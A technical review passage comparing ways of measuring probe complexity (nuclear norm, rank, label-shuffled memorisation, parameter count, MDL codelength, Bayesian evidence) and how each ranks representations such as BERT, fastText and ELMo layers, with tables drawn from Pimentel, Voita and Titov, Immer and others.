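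The table shows accuracy on ImageNet, a set of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The linear probe uses all the labels, and its score is how often its top guess is right. The other columns show how often the right class is among the top five guesses of much larger classifiers.

| Pretraining method | Linear, all labels | 1% of labels | 10% of labels | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive predictive coding | 71.5 | 77.1 | 90.5 | 96.2 |
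| AMDIM | 68.1 | 67.4 | 85.8 | 92.2 |
| PIRL | 63.6 | 57.2 | 83.8 | |
| BigBiGAN | 61.3 | 55.2 | 78.8 | 87.0 |
| Rotation prediction | 55.4 | 57.5 | 86.4 | |
| Instance discrimination | 54.0 | 39.2 | 77.4 | |

Two of 15 pairs change order between the linear probe and 1 percent of labels, and three change order between the linear probe and 10 percent. All of these pairs include rotation prediction, whose figures come from different papers with different networks. Hénaff and colleagues themselves tested contrastive predictive coding, AMDIM and BigBiGAN with the same classifier on frozen features, and these three keep the same order in every column.

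They also compared pretrained features with raw pixels, this time adjusting the encoder's weights during training (fine-tuning). The pretrained features did better at all seven dataset sizes, from 1 to 100 percent of the labels. The pretrained network needed between a half and a fifth as many labels to match or beat the one trained on pixels.

Newell and Deng (2020), in *How Useful is Self-Supervised Pretraining for Visual Tasks?*, found the order much less stable. They rendered synthetic images to get as many labels as they wanted, and tested four pretraining methods on recognising objects, estimating their pose, segmenting scenes and estimating depth. The order of the methods varied between settings, and linear-probe accuracy did not correlate with performance after fine-tuning.

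They measure the value of pretraining as a saving in labels:

$$U(n) = \frac{\hat n}{n} - 1$$

Here $\hat n$ is the number of labels with which a network trained from scratch matches the accuracy that the pretrained network reaches with $n$. If the pretrained network needs 1,000 labels and the network trained from scratch needs 3,000, the utility is 2. Utility compares the two sample complexities as a ratio, at a tolerance that changes with $n$. It tended to fall as the number of labels grew, and most often it reached zero, meaning the two networks were equally accurate, before the accuracy of the network trained from scratch had levelled off. These results come from fine-tuning, which changes the representation, so they apply only indirectly to probes, which leave it frozen.

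### How many examples a comparison needs

Some apparent changes of order are noise. Zhu and colleagues asked how much data it takes to tell two probing results apart. They trained logistic regression on sentence vectors from BERT and from GloVe, an older set of fixed word vectors, to predict whether a sentence is in the past or present tense. BERT was ahead by about three points in most samples. A test set of 1,024 sentences was too small to detect this difference in at least 80 percent of simulated experiments, but 4,096 sentences were enough. When they damaged BERT by training it on scrambled text, accuracy at detecting swapped words fell by 9 to 15 points, and 256 test sentences were enough to detect the drop.

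Their significance test, McNemar's, counts only the test items on which exactly one of the two probes is right. If the first probe alone is right on a share $p_{10}$ of the items and the second alone on a share $p_{01}$, a standard approximation for the number of test items needed, at the usual 5 percent significance level, is

$$n_{\text{test}} \approx 7.85\,\frac{p_{01}+p_{10}}{(p_{01}-p_{10})^2}$$

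Detecting a gap of one point, with shares of 3 and 2 percent, takes about 3,900 items. Detecting a gap of a tenth of a point, with shares of 2.55 and 2.45 percent, takes about 390,000. Many gaps between neighbouring layers are about this small.

Zhu and colleagues also derive recommended training-set sizes from a bound in learning theory, but these sizes are far too low. The bound depends on the number of possible probes. A probe with $D + 1$ weights of 32 bits each can take $2^{32(D+1)}$ forms, but they count only $2^{32} \times (D+1)$. For vectors with 768 entries, correcting this multiplies the recommendation by about 350. The recommendation for BERT and GloVe, based on the smallest pilot sample, would rise from 325,000 training examples to over 100 million, too many for the recommendation to be useful. The results about test sets come from simulation and don't depend on the bound.

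More test examples make the estimate of the gap at one training size more precise, but only more training examples can show whether the curves cross later. Zhu and colleagues always use four training examples for each test example, so their test set grows with their training set. A gap may therefore become detectable because the noise shrinks or because the gap itself grows. For layers 0 and 1 of ELMo at 461 words, a larger test set could settle which has the lower loss at that size, but it could not show that layer 0 would end up with about twice the loss of layer 1.

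## Do rank, norm and memorisation capacity put different models in the same order?

Rank and nuclear norm put different models in nearly the same order, while label-shuffled complexity differs from both more often. The main evidence comes from Pimentel and colleagues, who scored the same representations by all three measures on two tasks in five languages, giving 78 pairs of representations to compare. Rank and norm order three of these pairs differently. Label-shuffled complexity orders ten pairs differently from norm and ten differently from rank, but in each case seven of the ten compare the same two simple baselines across tasks and languages.

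### Six representations in five languages

The experiment covers multilingual BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa, three language models from 2018 and 2019 that give a word a vector that depends on the sentence it appears in. ALBERT and RoBERTa were trained only on English text, so they appear only in the English results. The fourth representation, fastText, gives each word one fixed vector built from fragments of the word's spelling.

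The other two are baselines that start with a random vector for each word type. The "random" baseline keeps these vectors fixed, while the "one-hot" baseline trains them together with the probe. The name "one-hot" is reasonable because a one-hot code followed by a trainable layer also gives each word one adjustable vector.

The first task is part-of-speech tagging with the tags of Universal Dependencies (at most 17), a collection of annotated texts in many languages. The second is arc labelling, in which the probe receives the vectors of two grammatically connected words and predicts their relation, such as subject or object. The languages are Basque, English, Finnish, Marathi and Turkish.

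For each combination of language, task and representation, Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 linear probes with different penalties on the nuclear norm, 50 linear probes with different limits on rank, and 50 MLPs whose complexity they measured using shuffled labels. They computed the Pareto hypervolume, which is the area under the curve of best accuracy at each level of complexity, scaled between 0 and 1. The English results follow.

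| Representation | Tagging, norm | Tagging, rank | Tagging, label-shuffled | Arcs, norm | Arcs, rank | Arcs, label-shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| BERT | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| RoBERTa | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| fastText | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| One-hot | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
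| Random | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.61 |

For English tagging, norm and rank put 13 of the 15 pairs of models in the same order. They put BERT and RoBERTa in opposite orders, and RoBERTa and fastText have the same norm score to two decimals. Kendall's tau is therefore (13 − 1)/15, or 0.80.

### Kendall's tau for every task and language

The same calculation, without a correction for ties, gives these values for all ten combinations.

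| Task and language | Pairs | Norm and rank | Norm and label-shuffled | Rank and label-shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging, English | 15 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Tagging, Basque | 6 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Tagging, Finnish | 6 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Tagging, Marathi | 6 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Tagging, Turkish | 6 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Arcs, English | 15 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Arcs, Basque | 6 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
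| Arcs, Finnish | 6 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Arcs, Marathi | 6 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Arcs, Turkish | 6 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Average tau | | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Total reversals | 78 | 3 | 10 | 10 |

The average of 0.89 for norm and rank overstates how interchangeable they are. Of the 78 pairs, 58 include a baseline, and norm and rank agree on all of them. The other 20 pairs compare two pretrained representations, which is the comparison most researchers want. Norm and rank put 14 of these in the same order, reverse three and tie on three, for a tau of 0.55.

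When the comparison between one-hot and random vectors is excluded, label-shuffled complexity and rank each put three of the remaining 68 pairs in the opposite order from norm.

For the three language models, Pimentel and colleagues also measured complexity with both words and labels shuffled. Compared with shuffling only the labels, this never reversed the order of any two models and changed no score by more than 0.02.

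### BERT and fastText in Basque and Finnish

The clearest disagreements are in Basque and Finnish tagging. In both languages, fastText places above BERT when measured by norm but below it when measured by rank. Both measures use linear probes on the same vectors and labels, and differ only in how they limit the probe.

| Tagging | BERT, norm | fastText, norm | BERT, rank | fastText, rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
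| Basque | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| English | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Finnish | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Marathi | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Turkish | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

The Finnish reversal is more convincing than the Basque one. The gaps in Finnish are 0.04 and 0.02 in opposite directions, while the gap under norm in Basque is only 0.01. The reversal of BERT and RoBERTa in English is similarly fragile, since rank separates them by only 0.01. Pimentel and colleagues do not report how much the areas would vary if they retrained the probes. The frontier also keeps only the best probe at each level of complexity, so a single lucky run can raise it.

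One possible cause of the reversal is that the norm depends on the scale of the vectors and the rank does not. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proposes that a family of probes should stay the same under any affine change of coordinates, which is true of probes limited by rank but not of probes limited by norm. Pimentel and colleagues do not report bringing the pretrained vectors to a common scale, so we cannot tell from their results how much of the reversal rescaling would remove.

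The disagreement affects one of Pimentel and colleagues' main conclusions. They write that fastText and one-hot vectors dominate BERT at every norm in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, so tagging gives no reason to think that BERT contains more syntactic information. One-hot vectors have a smaller area than BERT in all three languages, so the claim can only mean that at least one of the two beats BERT at each norm. They put most of the rank results in an appendix because they found the trend similar. But by rank, BERT has the largest area in Basque and Finnish, and fastText still beats it only in Turkish.

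### A probe can shrink without losing accuracy

Plotting accuracy against norm has a more basic problem. Dividing every weight and constant of a linear probe by ten also divides all its scores by ten, so the highest-scoring tag stays the same. The new probe has a tenth of the norm and the same accuracy. Repeating the division brings the norm as close to zero as desired without changing the accuracy.

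Shrinking all of a linear probe's weights and biases by the same factor doesn't change its predictions, so a frontier that included every possible linear probe would be flat at the best accuracy for every norm above zero. The published curves rise gradually only because they are limited to the probes that training produced. Training minimises the loss plus the penalty, and larger weights can lower the loss by making the probe more confident. A strong penalty leads to a small probe with different predictions, which is usually less accurate than a shrunken copy of a large probe.

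The norm hypervolume thus describes how accuracy improves as a researcher relaxes the penalty, not the smallest norm at which a linear probe can reach a given accuracy. Plotting loss against norm would avoid this problem, since shrinking a good probe makes it less confident and raises its loss. Rank also avoids it, since scaling a probe does not change its rank.

### Why one-hot vectors win at very low norms

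One-hot vectors give the most accurate probes in all five languages when norms are very small. Pimentel and colleagues call this result "quite stunning". They point out that an earlier experiment, which showed BERT ahead of ELMo at every rank, left out such simple baselines. They argue that one-hot vectors would be the best representation of grammar if a researcher cared only about simplicity.

Their explanation is that a word's identity is the most useful clue in these tasks, and a very simple probe can use little else. To test how well identity alone predicts the tags, they used a lookup table that gives each known word its most frequent tag in the training data and each unknown word the most frequent tag overall.

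| Tagging | Basque | English | Finnish | Marathi | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the lookup table | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Norm hypervolume, one-hot | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Norm hypervolume, BERT | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

The hypervolume is the average height of the frontier between norms of 0 and 400. A probe on one-hot vectors receives only the word's identity, so it can hardly do better than the lookup table. The average height of its frontier is within 0.03 of the lookup table's score in every language, so the probe must reach that score at a very small norm and stay there. BERT's curve starts lower than the one-hot curve and, in English, ends well above it.

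The one-hot representation probably also gets a lower norm because its word vectors are trained. The penalty applies to the probe's matrix $W$ but not to these vectors, so training can double every vector and halve $W$, which halves the norm without changing the predictions. BERT's vectors are frozen, so any scaling the predictions need has to come from $W$.

A probe on true, frozen one-hot codes would look far more complex. Suppose a vocabulary of 10,000 words divides evenly among 16 tags, and $W$ has a weight of 3 for each word's usual tag and zeros elsewhere. This gives the usual tag a probability of 0.57. Each row then has 625 weights of 3, so its length is $3\sqrt{625} = 75$. No two rows share a nonzero column, so these lengths are also the singular values, and the nuclear norm is 16 × 75 = 1,200, three times the cap of 400. Making the word vectors trainable moves most of this complexity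 into the vectors, which the nuclear norm of $W$ does not include.

A limit on rank affects the two arrangements in the same way, because a matrix of rank 10 gives scores of rank at most 10 whether it is applied to a table of trained word vectors or to true one-hot codes. In nine of the ten combinations of task and language, one-hot vectors are further behind BERT by rank than by norm, as one would expect if the norm undercounts their complexity. But the two areas average over different kinds of limits, so this comparison is only suggestive.

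*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a property as "more encoded" if a simpler probe can extract it. If a probe with a small enough norm counts as simple, part of speech would be more encoded in a vector that only identifies the word than in BERT's vectors.

### One-hot against random vectors

One-hot vectors score higher than random vectors in all ten combinations of language and task under both norm and rank. Under label-shuffled complexity, they score lower in seven, tie in English tagging, and score higher only in English and Finnish arc labelling. The gap can change a lot, as in Turkish arc labelling, where one-hot vectors score 0.61 and random vectors 0.43 under norm, but 0.30 and 0.45 under label-shuffled complexity.

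One likely reason is that trainable word vectors also make shuffled labels easier to memorise. A small probe on random vectors can adjust only its own weights, while even the smallest probe on one-hot vectors can also adjust a separate vector for each word in the training data. Every probe on one-hot vectors therefore counts as fairly complex. This reduces the area, because the hypervolume counts accuracy as zero below the complexity of the simplest probe. If the simplest probe memorises 50 percent of the shuffled labels and the best accuracy on real tags is 85 percent, the area is at most (1 − 0.5) × 0.85, or 0.43. If it memorises only 30 percent, the area can reach 0.60.

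This would also explain why one-hot vectors score only 0.28 on arcs in Marathi, against 0.45 for random vectors. The Marathi treebank has fewer than 500 sentences, so many of its words occur only once. A probe with an adjustable vector for such a word can always memorise its shuffled tag.

On this explanation, the measures disagree because norm counts only the matrix $W$, while memorisation accuracy reflects everything that training adjusts, including the word vectors.

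### Changing the measure and the probe together

Pimentel and colleagues computed norm and rank for linear probes but label-shuffled complexity for MLPs with zero to five hidden layers. When two models switch order between norm and label-shuffled complexity, either the measure or the type of probe could therefore be responsible.

Random vectors can gain the most from an MLP because similar words do not have similar random vectors. A linear probe therefore has to assign thousands of unrelated vectors to the right tags with a limited number of weights, while an MLP with many hidden units can memorise more of these assignments. The published areas fit this account. Moving from norm to label-shuffled complexity raises the area for random vectors in eight of the ten combinations, but raises only one of the other 34 areas, the one for RoBERTa on English arcs.

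Studies that change only the type of probe differ in how much the model rankings change. In Li and colleagues' comparison of image encoders, replacing linear probes with MLPs reversed the order of two of the 15 pairs. In *GENEB*, a benchmark of 40 models trained on DNA sequences, Ledneva, Nuridinov and Kuznetsov (2026) report that the linear-probe rankings are stable under nonlinear probing.

Rankings of speech models are less stable. Zaiem, Kemiche and colleagues (2023), in *Speech Self-Supervised Representations Benchmarking*, found that changing the probe's architecture greatly changed how the models ranked. *Speech Self-Supervised Representation Benchmarking* (2023) cites earlier work on models trained without labels, in which moving from linear probes to MLPs changed the best model settings and allowed smaller representations. Speech probes also vary more than those in Pareto Probing,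 since they include recurrent networks that combine information over time.

The Pareto Probing data could partly separate the two explanations. About eight of the 50 MLPs in each set should have no hidden layers, which makes them linear probes. Computing the label-shuffled area from these alone would keep the type of probe fixed, though eight probes give only a rough frontier. Retraining the rank-limited probes on shuffled labels would be a better test, because each probe would then have a rank, a norm and a memorisation accuracy.

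### Crossing curves and the cap of 400

When two accuracy curves cross, which one has the larger area under it depends on the largest norm included. Suppose that one-hot vectors allow 85 percent accuracy at any norm, while a contextual model's accuracy rises steadily from 50 percent at a norm of zero to 95 percent at 100 and then stays level. Both curves are invented, but they resemble the English tagging results.

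| Cap on the norm | Area, one-hot | Area, contextual model | Larger area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.85 | 0.73 | One-hot |
| 200 | 0.85 | 0.84 | One-hot |
| 400 | 0.85 | 0.89 | Contextual |
| 700 | 0.85 | 0.92 | Contextual |

The order changes at a cap of 225. As the cap grows, the flat part of each curve makes up more of the area, and the ranking approaches one by best accuracy. Pimentel and colleagues use a cap of 400 for tagging and arc labelling and draw their norm curves for dependency parsing up to 700, without explaining either value. Rank has a natural maximum, the number of labels, so it does not need an arbitrary cap. But merging some of the tags would shorten the scale and might change the order.

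Some properties need much larger norms. *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm* (2026) trained linear probes to read a count from the vectors after a transformer's first block, varying the penalty on the squared weights. The best accuracy was 67.1 percent, at an average norm of 2,341. The paper suggests that the weights have to be large to amplify the small differences between the vectors for neighbouring counts. The norm here is the length of the weight vector, which equals the nuclear norm for a probe with a single output. A cap of 400 would exclude most of the curve of accuracy against norm.

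Removing the penalty raised the average norm to 3,440 but lowered accuracy to 63.3 percent, which the paper attributes to overfitting. Pimentel and colleagues expected any penalty to lower test accuracy in their own experiments because their linear probes underfit, but this does not hold for every probing task. When accuracy falls at large norms, the Pareto frontier stays level, so it does not show the decline.

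### Would harder tasks remove the disagreements?

Pimentel and colleagues attribute the surprising orders to the tasks. A lookup table correctly tags 86 percent of English words and labels 68 percent of English arcs, so a representation that uses context has little room to improve on one that does not. They argue for probing with tasks that depend on the whole sentence, and they try dependency parsing, in which the probe has to find every word's grammatical head.

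Their probe is a simplified version of a standard parser. Two MLPs process each word's vector, one treating the word as a possible head and the other as a possible dependent. A learned matrix scores every pairing of head and dependent in the sentence, and each word gets the head with the highest score. They removed the original parser's recurrent network, which mixed in context, so that any information about context must come from the representation. To measure complexity, they shuffle the heads within each sentence and record how many the probe memorises.

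In English, the hypervolume on this task is 0.57 for both BERT and ALBERT, 0.54 for RoBERTa and 0.40 for fastText. In most languages, BERT's lead over fastText under label-shuffled complexity grows with task difficulty.

| BERT minus fastText | Tagging | Arc labelling | Parsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| English | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Finnish | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| Marathi | −0.07 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
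| Turkish | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Marathi is the exception, with 0.25 for BERT and 0.27 for fastText. Its tiny treebank is a plausible cause, because a probe may need more labelled sentences to learn how BERT's vectors encode grammar. Pimentel and colleagues don't discuss this case, and conclude generally that contextual representations contain much more knowledge of syntax.

Of the two easier tasks, the measures agree more on arc labelling, where the lookup table does worse, than on tagging. All three reversals between norm and rank are in tagging. Of the ten reversals between norm and label-shuffled complexity, seven are in tagging and three in arc labelling. The measures probably agree more on arc labelling because the representations differ more there and small differences between the measures matter less.

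The same comparison cannot be made for dependency parsing, because Pimentel and colleagues report parsing hypervolumes only for label-shuffled complexity. Their plotted curves suggest that the measures still disagree about one-hot vectors. One-hot vectors have the smallest label-shuffled hypervolume in all five languages, below even random vectors (0.32 against 0.39 in English), but they again give the best results when the norm is very small.

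The original abstract also risks circularity when it supports parsing by noting that its results "conform closer to accepted rankings" of the representations. If researchers choose tasks because they put BERT first, the resulting order is not evidence that BERT contains more grammar. The lookup table is the stronger argument for harder tasks because it does not depend on which model ranks first.

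### Choosing the best probe for each representation

Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, object that a Pareto hypervolume depends on the choice of complexity measure. They propose to score each representation by its Bayesian evidence:

$$\max_{P}\; \log \int p(z_{1:n} \mid h_{1:n}, \theta)\; p(\theta \mid P)\, d\theta$$

Here $P$ specifies a type of probe and a prior over its weights $\theta$. The integral is the average probability that probes drawn from this prior assign to the correct labels. The score is low for a very simple type of probe because none of its members fit the labels, and low for an overly flexible type because few of its members do. Apart from the maximum over $P$, this is the ideal codelength with the sign reversed. Immer and colleagues approximate it, and they score each representation with whichever probe gives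 the highest value, choosing from a linear probe and MLPs with one or two hidden layers.

Immer and colleagues' results suggest that some of the surprising orders are real. In Turkish, fastText scores higher than BERT on all four word-level tasks, including part-of-speech tagging. Norm, rank and label-shuffled complexity also put fastText first for Turkish tagging, so four measures agree. Immer and colleagues attribute this to Turkish building words from chains of suffixes, which fastText can capture through its spelling fragments. On arc labelling, BERT beats fastText in every language they tested, and it beats or ties with fastText in all 15 of Pimentel and colleagues' comparisons. Immer and colleagues did not test Basque or Finnish, so their results cannot show which order is right in the two cases where norm and rank disagree.

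The evidence still depends on the researcher's choice of architectures and of the prior's form. Immer and colleagues reduce the effect of these choices by tuning the strength of the weight penalty to maximise the evidence. They also found that the best probe was usually nonlinear for every word-level and arc-labelling representation except pure noise, so limiting the comparison to linear probes could disadvantage some representations more than others.

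There seems to be no direct replication of Pareto Probing from 2025 or 2026, but other controls give similar results. *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations* (2025) predicted seven measures of a question's grammatical complexity, such as its length and the depth of its parse tree. Either a probe on a multilingual language model or a fine-tuned version of the model had the lowest prediction error on six of the seven. Methods using TF-IDF, which represents a text by how often each word occurs in it, with more weight on rare words, had the highest selectivity on four. As with one-hot vectors at small norms, features based on word identity rank much higher once the score accounts for complexity.

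## Does counting a probe's parameters give the same order as counting its bits?

Counting parameters and counting bits can rank two models in opposite orders, because a model with longer vectors gets a larger probe even if most of the extra weights do nothing. Parameter count usually can't rank the layers of one model, since the same probe has the same number of weights on each layer. Codelength depends much less on the probe's size, but it requires choices such as a prior or a block schedule, which can also change the order.

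### Two models of different width

A linear probe for 45 tags has 45 × *d* weights on vectors with *d* entries. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, study seven Pythia language models, whose vectors range from 512 to 4,096 entries. A 45-tag probe would have 23,040 weights on the narrowest model and 184,320 on the widest.

As an invented example, suppose the probe's loss is 0.30 bits per tag on the narrow model and 0.10 on the wide one. A two-part code consists of the weights followed by the tags. For the 950,028 training words of the Penn Treebank, it has the following lengths in thousands of bits (kbits).

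| Bits per weight | Narrow model (weights + tags) | Wide model (weights + tags) | Shorter code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 + 285 = 308 | 184 + 95 = 279 | Wide |
| 2 | 46 + 285 = 331 | 369 + 95 = 464 | Narrow |
| 32 | 737 + 285 = 1,022 | 5,898 + 95 = 5,993 | Narrow |

The order changes at about 1.2 bits per weight. At 32 bits per weight, the wide model's extra weights add 5.4 bits for every tag in the corpus, while sending a tag without a probe takes only 5.5 bits. The wide model would therefore rank below almost any narrow model, however well its probe predicted the tags.

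Giving the probes on both models the same number of weights does not solve the problem. With 23,040 weights, a linear probe on the narrow model needs no rank restriction. On the wide model, a probe of rank *r* needs *r* × (45 + 4,096) weights, so the same number allows a rank of at most 5.

Some of the weights may also be useless. If a researcher appends 3,584 zeros to every vector of the narrow model, the probe has eight times as many weights but makes the same predictions. A variational code with a fixed prior doesn't get longer, because no prediction depends on the new weights. Training leaves their distribution equal to the prior, so the divergence between the two is zero.

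Real probes also contain many weights that take almost no bits to encode. Voita and Titov's main probe has 2,069,000 weights on ELMo's 1,024-entry vectors. Its variational code for the tags at layer 1 is 85 kbits. This covers both the weights and the tags, so the weights average at most 0.04 bits each. The lowest figure in the table, 1 bit per weight, would overstate their code length by a factor of at least 24.

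### What remains after pruning

Voita and Titov list the inputs and hidden units that remain after variational training. Multiplying the sizes of neighbouring layers gives the number of weights left.

| ELMo layer and labels | Inputs and hidden units kept | Weights left | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, real tags | 406, 33, 49 | 17,220 | 0.8% |
| 1, real tags | 664, 55, 35 | 40,020 | 1.9% |
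| 2, real tags | 750, 75, 41 | 61,170 | 3.0% |
| 0, control tags | 427, 214, 137 | 126,861 | 6.1% |
| 1, control tags | 824, 272, 260 | 306,548 | 14.8% |
| 2, control tags | 815, 308, 481 | 420,813 | 20.3% |

At layers 0 and 1, an MLP that starts with 45 times as many weights as a linear probe ends up with fewer than the linear probe's 46,080. The MLP's original size also doesn't show that real and control tags need probes of very different sizes.

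Counting only the weights left after pruning still does not rank the layers as codelength does. On the real tags, layer 0 needs the smallest probe but has the longest code. Codelength ranks layer 1 first, then layer 2, then layer 0, so the two measures disagree on the order of two of the three pairs, and Kendall's tau is −0.33. Layer 0 contains no context for a probe to use, so its probe can be small and still predict many tags badly. Most of layer 0's code corrects those predictions, and a count of weights, before or after pruning, does not include that part of the code.

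Layer 0 again has the smallest pruned probe but the longest variational code on at least six of the seven tasks that Voita and Titov tried with another version of ELMo. On semantic roles, the published sizes aren't enough to tell which probe is smallest, because they don't show how the hidden units divide between the two phrases in each example.

Pruned size and codelength rank layers 1 and 2 in the same order for part of speech, constituents and named entities, but not for coreference. On coreference, the pruned probe for layer 2 is smaller, with roughly 9,600 weights compared with 10,400 for layer 1, but layer 1 has the shorter code. Voita and Titov give only one pruned architecture for each layer and task, so a gap that small could come from variation between training runs.

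### Ten probe sizes and five seeds

The smallest of Voita and Titov's ten probe settings has 53,450 weights and the largest has 39 times as many. Codelengths are in kbits.

| Code and labels | Smallest probe, layers 0, 1, 2 | Largest probe, layers 0, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Variational, real tags | 159, 82, 100 | 163, 85, 103 |
| Online, real tags | 164, 90, 114 | 173, 96, 115 |
| Variational, control tags | 336, 648, 875 | 267, 470, 612 |
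| Online, control tags | 438, 790, 1,016 | 302, 515, 717 |

On the real tags, the largest probe's code is at most 7 percent longer than the smallest probe's. On the control tags, the smallest probe's code is much longer than the largest probe's, because the smallest probe is too small to memorise a tag for every word. Voita and Titov's claim that codelength is stable across settings therefore holds on the real tags but not on the control tags. For each set of labels, the three layers rank in the same order in all ten settings.

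Accuracy also ranks layer 1 above layer 2 in all ten settings, by 0.2 to 0.7 points. A researcher who varied only the probe's size would conclude that this order is stable, but a different random seed reversed it without changing the order by codelength. Neither the size test nor the seed test varied the variational code's prior or the online code's block schedule.

### How the prior can change the order

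Suppose the prior for each weight is a Gaussian centred on zero with standard deviation *s*, and training gives the weight a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Sending the weight then takes

$$\log_2\frac{s}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2+\mu^2-s^2}{2s^2\ln 2}\ \text{bits}$$

Suppose the probes on two layers predict equally well. Layer A's probe needs 1,000 weights with a mean of 4, and layer B's needs 3,000 weights with a mean of 0.5. These weights all have σ = 0.1, and the other weights stay at the prior.

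| Prior standard deviation | Layer A | Layer B | Shorter code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.1 kbits | 8.4 kbits | B |
| 10 | 6.0 kbits | 17.8 kbits | A |

Large weights take more bits to encode than small ones under the narrow prior, which favours B. Under the wide prior, large and small weights take about 6 bits each, so the layer whose probe has fewer weights ranks first. Training would normally adjust the weights to the prior, so the choice of prior could affect the ranking less in practice.

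More data weakens the influence of the prior. Li and colleagues explain that for many reasonable priors, the code is longer than the one from the best-fitting weights by an amount that grows only logarithmically with the number of labels. If one layer allows a lower loss per label than another, the resulting difference in code length grows in proportion to the number of labels, so it eventually outweighs the choice of prior. However, the theory covers simpler models than neural networks, and the datasets are finite. In Voita and Titov's small relation classification task, the variational codes for layers 1 and 2 differ by only 0.4 kbits, a difference that another prior might well reverse.

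Li and colleagues also describe normalised maximum likelihood, a code that needs no prior. It takes the probability that the best-fitting probe gives to the actual labels, then divides it by the sum of the probabilities obtained by fitting the probe to each possible labelling in turn. A probe that could fit almost any labels therefore gets a long code. This resembles label-shuffled complexity, which tries one random labelling instead of all of them. With 45 tags and 950,028 words, there are too many labellings to compute the full sum.

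### How the block schedule can change the order

The online code uses a training procedure and a schedule of block sizes instead of a prior. Voita and Titov's first block contains 0.1 percent of the data, or about 950 tags. These tags are encoded without a model, so they take 5.2 kbits at every layer. A larger first block would hide more of the differences in how quickly a probe learns from each layer.

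Suppose a probe on layer A has a loss of 1.0 bits after 10 examples, 0.6 after 100 and 0.5 after 500. On layer B, the losses are 2.2, 0.5 and 0.4. If the blocks end at 10, 100, 500 and 1,000, the labels after the first block take

- 90 × 1.0 + 400 × 0.6 + 500 × 0.5 = 580 bits for A
- 90 × 2.2 + 400 × 0.5 + 500 × 0.4 = 598 bits for B

Layer A has the shorter code. If the first block ends at 100 instead, the remaining labels take 490 bits for A and 400 for B, so B's code is shorter. Both layers use the same schedule in each case, and the probes do not change.

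### Choosing the probe by Bayesian evidence

Immer and colleagues, who use the evidence to choose both the type of probe and the penalty on its weights, estimate it with a Laplace approximation. This treats the distribution over weights as a Gaussian around the best weights θ*. For a single penalty strength δ, it gives

$$\log p(z_{1:n}\mid h_{1:n}) \approx \log p(z_{1:n}\mid h_{1:n},\theta^*) - \frac{\delta}{2}\lVert\theta^*\rVert^2 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_i\log\frac{\lambda_i+\delta}{\delta}$$

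λ*ᵢ* measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in direction *i*. If the data do not constrain a direction, λ*ᵢ* is zero and the last term adds no bits for it. With δ = 1, a direction with λ*ᵢ* = 1,000 adds about 5 bits. The evidence therefore penalizes only the directions that the data constrain, whereas parameter count includes all of them.

Even linear probes with the same number of parameters can differ a good deal in effective complexity. On German part-of-speech tasks with BERT, Immer and colleagues found that as they weakened the regularization penalty, the gap between training and test loss grew and the model evidence fell.

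They then gave every weight of a linear probe its own penalty strength and tuned these strengths to maximise the evidence for English tagging. For each representation, the strengths fell into two groups, one so high that it shrank its weights to almost zero. This supports the pattern in Voita and Titov's pruned probes, using a different method. But tuning thousands of penalties on the labels also fits the prior to the data, and the evidence leaves out the bits needed to describe those penalties. A complete code would have to include those bits, and a wider representation would have more penalties to describe.

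### Masks that take one bit per entry

A probe can be a mask over a model's existing weights instead of a set of new real-valued weights. In *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) train a mask that sets some of BERT's weights to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The masked network then has to perform the task with a small classification head on top. During training, each mask entry can lie between 0 and 1 so that gradient descent can adjust it, and a penalty pushes the entries towards zero.

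Each mask entry takes one bit. Cao and colleagues compare the mask with an MLP that has one hidden layer and sits on top of the unmasked encoder, and they assume each MLP weight takes between 1 and 32 bits. They vary the mask's complexity by making one entry cover a whole matrix, a neuron or a single weight, and they vary the MLP's complexity by limiting its rank. The table gives the standard version of each probe. The parsing score counts words that are correctly attached and labelled, and the named-entity score is F1.

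| Probe | Bits | Tagging | Parsing | Named entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask over neurons | 55,296 | 93.39 | 86.86 | 87.94 |
| Full-rank MLP | 1.2 million to 37.7 million | 90.25 | 76.65 | 84.80 |

The bit counts assume, as Cao and colleagues do, that the encoder consists of 72 matrices of 768 by 768 weights. A third of these matrices are actually four times as large, so the mask could need up to twice as many bits, which is still far fewer than the MLP needs.

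The mask is more accurate than the MLP at any number of bits. This holds whatever precision is assumed for the MLP's weights, because the mask is already more accurate when each weight takes 1 bit, and higher precision only increases the MLP's bit count.

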